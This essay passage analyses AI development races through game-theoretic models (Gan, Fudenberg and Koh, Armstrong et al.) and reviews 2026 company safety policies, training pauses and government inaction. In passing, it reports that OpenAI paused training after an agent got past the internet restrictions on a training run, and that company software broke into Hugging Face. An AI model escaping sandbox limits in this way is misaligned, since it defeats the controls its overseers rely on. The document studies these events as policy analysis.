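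A winner-take-all prize would increase both. President Trump described AI as such a prize when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The paper reports disagreement about how long a victory would last. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and missile launchers or block its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even if a superintelligence made them, and others think spies would soon copy any advance. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American policy based on the prisoner's dilemma could start the race it was meant to win.

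Dung co-wrote both of these papers and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, so the three papers' conclusions are not independent.

Developers will also deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that cheats on one agreement may find that nobody cooperates with it on the next. Askell and her coauthors noted that this can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a Stag Hunt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies the idea to two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. The threat that both will race later can give each a reason to hold back now. Dasdan doubts that such threats work for AI, because players must be patient, see what the others are doing, and expect the game to continue. Askell and her coauthors also worried that if AI advances very quickly, a company might gain such a large lead by cheating once that there would be no later round in which to punish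 it.

The measures developers have discussed probably don't all face the same problem. A company gains little by being the only one without a published safety framework, so if anything holds such frameworks back, it is more likely to be waiting than free riding. But a company could gain a great deal by ignoring a limit on the pace of research while its rivals obeyed, so it would have a reason to cheat unless it believed that its own restraint made everyone considerably safer.

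### How disagreement about the risk changes the game

Nobody can observe *b* directly. Suppose an AI disaster would cost each actor 100, and one actor believes that each adoption of a safety measure lowers the chance of disaster by 4.5 percentage points. Its *b* is 4.5. Another actor, which expects each adoption to lower the chance by only 2 points, has a *b* of 2. They may agree about every commercial fact and still face different games. With *c* = 1, *d* = 6 and *g* = 2, and with all five actors sharing the same estimate, the results are:

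- Below 0.2 points, they would all rather that nobody adopted. Game theorists call this Deadlock.
- Between 0.2 and 3 points, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 3 and 7 points, they have an assurance problem.
- Above 7 points, each would adopt alone.

A group's fear of a disaster can therefore decide whether a common date is useless, insufficient, sufficient or unnecessary.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the risk has a similar effect. In each round, two players receive 2 each if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely, so without any danger they would have no reason to want mutual safety. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping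 disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. At 5% they are in Deadlock, while at 30% both would be better off if both were safe, although acting unsafely is still more tempting in each round.

Roussel and his coauthors reach a similar conclusion about states. In their model, which has not been peer reviewed, two countries each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing towards it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each country's choice depends largely on how bad it thinks losing control would be compared with the value of winning safely. If both think it would be bad enough, both pause. If neither is very worried, both race, which can be a prisoner's dilemma. In between, they face an assurance problem.

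In an in-between case that somewhat resembles chicken, the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to catch up. Unlike in chicken, where either side might give way, the countries' positions determine which one does. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly level. Pausing is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when neither country is sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

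Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Their evidence includes open letters and a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But polls of the public are weak evidence of what governments believe. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on competing. They might have done so in either an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't tell from their behavior which they were in.

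Real actors also disagree about how much adoption is worth. Suppose three of the five actors think each adoption is worth 4.5 to them and the other two think it is worth 2. The two skeptics will not adopt even if everyone else does. Each of the three worried actors can then count on only two others, and would lose 0.5 by adopting with them. So nobody adopts, although all five would be better off if everybody did.

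Schelling also allowed for such differences. In one of his examples, as much as nine-tenths of a group could gain by joining together, but the remaining tenth had too much to lose. Askell and her coauthors applied this point to AI companies. If less cautious companies see little danger in breaking an agreement, the cautious ones have good reason to distrust them and to fear what would happen if a careless company got ahead. The researchers therefore recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far companies' interests conflict, to make cooperation easier.

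In the example, persuading one of the two skeptics would change the result. Each of the four worried actors could then count on three others, and would gain 0.5 by adopting with them. A credible common date would work for those four, even though the remaining skeptic stayed out.

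## How much one developer's restraint achieves

The five-actor examples used invented numbers for *b*, the benefit an actor gets from its own restraint. Several economists have tried to derive that benefit, and the loss from holding back alone, from explicit assumptions about research, accidents and markets.

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another. But each team chooses its level of caution only once, so no team can react when another slows down.

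### Three developers and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, compares restraint by one developer with restraint by all. Its model follows three frontier developers from the point when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning to the point when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses, once, what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

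More capable models are more dangerous, and improving them quickly adds to the danger. Safety research reduces both risks as it accumulates. A developer that slows down spends more months with dangerous models, but it knows more about safety by the time it reaches each new level of capability. With Gan's numbers the second effect is larger, so delay lowers the risk of a catastrophe, which would ruin all three developers if it happened at any one of them.

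The developers also compete for a commercial prize, worth three times as much as everything else each stands to keep. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If one developer finishes a year before two rivals who finish together, its chance is 55%, compared with about 33% if all three finish at the same time.

Gan assumes that developers who race spend half their computing power on capability research. They then finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

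### When a developer accepts another month

If one of the three developers waits another month alone, it loses 2.75% of its expected payoff: 0.25% because everything it earns arrives later, and 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize. Its delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but the developer creates only a third of the industry's danger, so it removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting together.

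Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Lowering it by 1% (0.01) multiplies the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1.01. A developer that waits alone therefore benefits only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

Under a common rule, all three developers wait together. Nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, and they get the whole reduction in danger. They lose only the 0.25% from earning everything later, so waiting a month is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25%. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a cut of 8.3% brings it down to about 73%, while a cut of 0.25% lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

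More generally, let *V* be the hazard that a month's delay by everyone would remove, *n* the number of developers, *r* the monthly cost of earning later, *p* the prize's share of the industry's total value, and *k* the strength of the advantage from finishing a month earlier. A racing developer accepts the month if

*V* ≥ *nr* + *k*(*n* − 1)*p*

Under a common rule, the condition is only *V* ≥ *r*. Gan's baseline has *n* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *k* = 7.5% and *p* = 0.5.

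The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points, but it doesn't fully explain the race. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the developers would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger from its own research, they would spend 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. Spending reaches 50% only when the contest and the shared danger are both present, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes is more tempted by any gain from speed.

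### One developer slows down

The best common rule for the three developers would nearly halt capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of their computing power. They would take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75% to 6%. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the best option would be to use 7.7% of their computing power for capability research, which would still leave a 47% risk.

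When a single developer adopts the 0.06% pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Milder restraint gives similar proportions, as Gan's results show:

| Restrained developer's research | Each rival's research | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all do the same | Share of the joint reduction |
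|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the fall to 57% comes from the restrained developer's own research. If its rivals had carried on at 50%, the risk would still have dropped to about 61%. A cut from 75% to 57% would benefit the world enormously, though a common rule achieves much more.

Slowing down alone hurts the developer, however. Its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%, which is the exposure cost in this model. Suppose the prize is worth 300 and everything else each developer stands to keep is worth 100. Gan's payoff formula then gives each developer about 48 if all race and about 160 if all slow down. A developer that slows down alone gets about 38, and one that keeps racing at 50% while the other two slow down gets about 220.

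These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the slow pace would not hold. A common start date alone would not make the pledge hold.

Gan finds one way to slow the developers without imposing a limit on their pace. If they all published every capability finding immediately, each one's research would speed up the others as much as itself, so none could get ahead. They would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Real developers publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish, so this is more an explanation of why developers race than a practical plan.

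### Safer research, faster research

A developer might instead keep its pace and use more of its computing power for safety. In the model, this lowers the risk but also makes racing more attractive. If every developer had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing developers would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on pace would lower it to 4%.

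Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would respond by raising capability research to 61% of their computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66%. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Because developers respond this way, Gan expects the accord to leave the race as fast as before.

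### How much depends on the assumptions

The 8.3% depends partly on Gan's assumption that racing developers spend 50% on capability research. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce exactly that figure, so the model cannot be evidence that real developers would race that hard. The model is useful for comparing one developer's restraint with a common rule, although that comparison also changes with the inputs.

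If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of the baseline 75%, a racing developer accepts another month if it lowers the hazard by at least 1.7%. That is about seven times the reduction needed under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the baseline. A common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Gan gives the effect of one developer's restraint only for the 75% case, but the same formula allows a rough estimate for the 25% case. If its rivals did not react, a lone developer at the slow pace would cut the risk from 25% to about 18.5%, which is 31% of the reduction under a common rule.

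If the risk from development at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the 50% race, because the danger is so small that developers would go faster than that even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, though those estimates are not specifically about development at full speed.

How rivals react to one developer's restraint depends on the size of the prize. When one developer slows down, its rivals are more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them reason to be careful, but they are also in a closer contest with each other, so each month's lead matters more. With three developers, a small act of restraint makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of what each one has at stake. If it is worth less, they speed up. In Gan's baseline the prize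 is worth exactly three times the rest, and the rivals' cut from 50% to 35% is a response to a very large act of restraint.

The model also leaves out income from customers, so developers in it lose nothing when they move computing power from customers to research. As a result, it probably understates the cost of racing. Each developer also chooses one pace and keeps to it, so none can punish a rival for breaking a promise.

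### Would rivals follow?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a different choice, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the three economists work, gives a more hopeful view of lone restraint than Gan's in its summary of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026). According to the summary, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, and all can end up better off.

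The summary gives no figure for how much the competitors would slow down, so they may still do much less than a common rule would require. The models also differ in what a firm gives up to go faster, which may explain part of the disagreement. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model the firm gives up safety work, while in Gan's it gives up service to customers and safety spending is fixed.

Both models imply that more competitors make the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues had found. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and that splitting it among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power. If the danger from the industry at any given pace does not depend on the number of developers, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with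 four or five. If each newcomer adds a danger of its own, the developers may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to end up worse off. A firm that stays out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and call for regulation but still invest billions in it. They might sincerely want common rules, because these would remove the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a company that wanted rules mainly to hold back its rivals could make the same public statements.

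### When developers can watch each other

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh are more optimistic than Gan about voluntary restraint. Their paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that keep adjusting their speed and can see what each other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and pacing means advancing no faster than that. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

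The outcome depends on the danger from racing, *λ*. Let *s* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

- If *λ* is below (1 − *s*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Racing is safe enough to be worth it even if both do it.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *s*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *s*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
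- If *λ* is above (1 − *s*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

Between the two limits, the firms face an assurance problem, so a common date could help. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *s* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.9. By their formulas, if two firms start level at the limit of what safety research can handle, each would get 0.40 from pacing together and about 0.345 from racing together, in units of initial profit. In their example of going alone, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up again once the rival catches up. It gets 0.3396, only about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, but that difference is enough to make it race.

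Gan's pledge fails because a developer that breaks it faces no response. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond by racing too, but only if they notice the cheating in time. A company's most advanced models are often used internally and not yet released. If rivals learn of a model six months after it exists, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm can secretly build a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the danger is low, pacing fails even if rivals find out after a very short delay. At intermediate danger, it lasts only if the delay is short enough, and when the danger is high enough, it can last despite a delay of any length.

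A developer may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting evaluators inside the company, which could shorten or end the delay. More information makes the race safer in their model but more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival to decide how much risk to take, but they can't punish that rival later.

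Fudenberg and Koh leave out two important possibilities, that a firm could speed up safety research and that a third firm could enter while the two hold back. Their result also requires the fear of disaster to restrain a firm, which it does not do in other models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe deters nobody, however large it would be, because the danger enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy their systems.

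### When everyone must wait

Developers may also respond to a common rule in ways that defeat its purpose. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", considers two firms that each decide when to release a model. Waiting makes a model better and safer, but the first firm to release wins more of the market, so both release too early. Promises to wait change nothing if a firm can break them without consequences, but both firms can wait longer if rivals can see a broken promise and punish it.

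Qi then supposes that a regulator makes each firm wait a fixed period between announcing that its model is ready and releasing it, and forbids the firm to improve the model during the wait. According to Qi, firms would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait. Customers would get the model on the same day as they would without the rule, but it would be less finished and less safe. A rule that requires a minimum quality would avoid this, because a firm would gain nothing by rushing its announcement.

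The proof does not seem to support this result. In Qi's appendix, the wait reduces the payoffs from announcing first and from following by the same factor, which cancels out. The firms should therefore announce on the day they would otherwise have released. The model would then reach customers later and be no worse.

Qi also acknowledges that waiting improves the model if the firm can keep working on it. This matters for a common period of outside testing, which could either let developers fix the problems testers find or require them to release the version they submitted. But Qi assumes that longer development always makes an AI model safer, whereas in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the progress of AI creates the danger. A rule that gives developers more time to finish each AI model could reduce the risk of a careless release but do little to slow the race to build the next one.

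## What AI developers have done alone

In several of these models, a developer loses by slowing down before its rivals do. Leading developers have written much the same belief into their safety policies. But in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each slowed some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

### What the safety policies make conditional on rivals

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy that matched the dangers of its models with the protections they would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in the original version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the promise, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept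 the risks acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic explained that it faced a collective action problem, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeats the explanation. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, Anthropic argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. But Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a loss it expected but had not yet suffered.

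The July version, 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' position or conduct would change what Anthropic must do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

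- Anthropic is clearly ahead. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every close competitor is careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will at least match their protections and will delay until it can.
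- One competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic has thus promised to delay only where doing so would put it at little competitive disadvantage, either because nobody is close enough to overtake it or because its rivals have accepted similar burdens. It has not promised to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, the case that most worries people. Its second commitment applies only if every rival accepts similar burdens, so a single holdout releases Anthropic from it, whereas the actors in the earlier assurance problem needed only most of the others to join.

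The rest of the policy depends much less on rivals. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models already create similar dangers, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. In April 2026, it also clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026). It can still pause alone, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

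Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. First it must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

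OpenAI's requirements therefore apply until a rival behaves carelessly, while Anthropic's promise to match its rivals applies only once they have all shown that they are careful. OpenAI's version leaves more protection in place when developers don't know what their rivals are doing. OpenAI's clause also covers only releases, so a rival's private use of a dangerous model would not give OpenAI grounds to relax its rules. The clause may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

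Google DeepMind has made the related point that the value of some safeguards depends on wide adoption. This concerns what a company achieves by acting alone more than what it loses. If thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from a competitor, one company's excellent security does little to protect the public, even if the company loses no customers by adopting it.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

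OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents and alarming test results. Sam Altman said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported. On 7 August OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, because it could not "rule out" that the model had critical cyberattack abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both the break-in and the test results as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. One kind of training stopped for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past the internet restrictions on a training run, the Press Trust of India reported.

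These pauses surely made other people safer, but OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons for them. A company whose software has just broken into another company's systems faces angry customers, lawsuits and hostile legislators if it happens again. Pausing to fix a dangerous fault may therefore be in the company's interest, whatever rivals do. The new monitoring is better evidence of a sacrifice, because Constantin estimated that it takes about 20% extra computing power, which rivals without such monitoring don't need.

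OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, the Associated Press reported on 29 September 2026 (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*). OpenAI said it holds such models back when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame (*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026).

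The delay may also have cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with spare computing power, because a company that can't meet demand loses fewer sales by postponing its next product. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was so heavily used.

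Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He apparently thought Meta's delay showed that companies could look after safety separately. A delay for security is at least partly self-protection, and his remarks don't show how much Meta gave up.

The US government forced some of the year's delays, so they are not evidence of what a developer will do alone. Its export controls made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

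On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. By then, its models had been involved in incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. Anthropic has also delayed work when no incident forced it to, and those delays are harder to explain as damage control.

Anthropic kept an earlier Mythos model from general release from February to June. Dario Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post on techtrenches.dev. However, withholding a model from customers costs revenue without necessarily slowing work on the next one, because the developer can still use the unreleased model for its own research.

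Delaying training gives up ground in the race more directly. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

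The real setback was probably smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) noted, and released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. It also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Part of that work protects Anthropic's own property, since stolen weights would help its competitors. Improvements in alignment benefit outsiders more, so the delay looks like a mixture of self-protection and restraint for others' sake.

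These cases show that developers sometimes move first. They are much weaker evidence that competition doesn't limit how far a developer will go. The known delays lasted from two weeks to about four months, and no company has come close to the delay of more than four years that the best common rule would impose in Gan's model.

### Amodei's test case

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check a company's training methods and safety practices as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and it was the only step Amodei was willing to take alone. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with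 authoritarian ones.

Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The blogger Manton Reece reproduced his message in a post also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, though *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Hassabis as more cautious. Only Altman matched the commitment that day. Shortly before the essay, he had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

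The steps differ mainly in how much a company stands to lose by taking them alone. Evaluators may leak secrets and take up staff time, but a company that admits them can go on building models as fast as before. It also benefits, because outsiders can back up its claims to customers and regulators. If the arrangement goes badly, the company can end it. A company that limits its own pace may lose its lead permanently. Amodei stressed that *coordinated* pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead, which implies that he expected a developer pacing itself alone to sacrifice some of both.

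A company can achieve more alone by inviting evaluators than by slowing down. Evaluators can find faults in its training even if no other company lets them in. If only one company slows down, the others can still create the same dangers a few months later. A company also doesn't need anyone's permission to invite evaluators, whereas competitors who agree to slow down may need government help to avoid breaking antitrust law.

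Yet the first step prepares for the other two. Amodei called it the key to verifying any later commitment to pace development, and Fudenberg and Koh suggested embedded evaluators for much the same reason. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. If a company takes only the first step, evaluators can report what they see but can't stop the company.

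Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also thinks leading by example works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, going first can give a company a hiring advantage that partly offsets its exposure.

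He is an interested party, but some independent evidence supports his account. GovAI counted 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and noted that laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on them. But frameworks and evaluators are both fairly cheap, and expensive measures have not spread in the same way. OpenAI's pauses, which came both before and after Amodei's essay, had separate causes.

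By November Anthropic had also adopted a short waiting period on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, roughly four to six times as long as the voluntary one. That ratio is only a rough guide to how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and might lengthen it. Still, it is consistent with a company that will accept a short delay alone and a much longer one if its competitors must also wait.

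### Is "we cannot act alone" an excuse?

A company that doesn't want to slow down can sound responsible by offering to do so if everyone else does, then waiting for someone to refuse. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner." Techtrenches.dev attributes such a pledge, made in June, to Anthropic, and says it "never has to be kept" because at least one competitor will never slow down.

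Judging by the title of his essay, Goertzel thought the September proposal was bound to fail. It met immediate refusals. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the idea as an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto reported. Someone who can predict that the others will decline risks little by offering to act together.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is worried, but points out that he was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The share sale went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Techtrenches.dev complains that no outsider can check the original schedule, and that only Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to resume. The shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay, although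 index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favor. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, which is why even techtrenches.dev believes the company did postpone something. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. If the exposure cost were only an excuse for the public, Anthropic would have had little reason to describe it to people who could sue over misleading claims. However, the warning doesn't show how large the cost is, and companies tend to list every risk they can think of.

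An honest company in an assurance problem would also make a conditional offer, so the offer's wording can't show whether the company is sincere. Its conduct is better evidence. We would expect a company using its rivals as an excuse to make no sacrifices before they act. Anthropic's six-week delay counts against that explanation, and so does OpenAI's monitoring, though less clearly.

Amodei has also proposed legislation that would let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model, including one from his own company. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI likewise wants international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. But the companies may be seeking regulatory capture, and supporting a law carries little risk while the president opposes it. These proposals are therefore weaker evidence of the companies' motives than the delays are.

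Both companies could make their promises harder to use as excuses. Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself judges whether its competitors are careful enough to trigger its commitments, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. A rival that wanted to trigger those commitments would not know exactly what to do. If the policy specified which rivals had to act, what measures they had to take and what evidence was required, other companies could meet those conditions and see whether Anthropic kept its promise.

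Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepts that the November essay was a step in the right direction but disagrees with it about going first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer to negotiate was serious, and resume slowly if China refused to stop racing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about whether stopping first would persuade China to join or give it time to catch up.

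## What governments have done alone

Unlike a safety rule that one developer adopts alone, a government's rule usually covers every company that sells in its territory, so none of them loses local customers to a rival with laxer standards. A government that acts alone worries instead that its industry will fall behind those of other countries, or that foreign companies will not sell their products in its market. Politicians often cite these worries as reasons to wait, but several governments have passed rules alone.

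### Where governments held back

The US federal government argues most openly against adopting AI safety rules first. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, wrote in a post that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The law professor Gilad Abiri cites the post in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

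Sacks was objecting to going first, but he chose a poor example. China already had binding rules on chatbots and similar services, and the American order placed little burden on developers, since it mainly required the quarterly reports described earlier. Competition with China is a much better reason to oppose limits on the pace of research than to oppose reporting requirements.

Members of Congress have used the same argument against the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it never became law. Its supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it.

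According to Abiri, American officials have also rejected a global pause and strict international limits on frontier models, because they expect authoritarian competitors to ignore them. Sacks complained that the United States had acted alone, whereas these officials fear that it would be alone in following the rules even after an agreement. A common start date could address Sacks's complaint, but addressing the officials' fear would also require a way to catch cheating.

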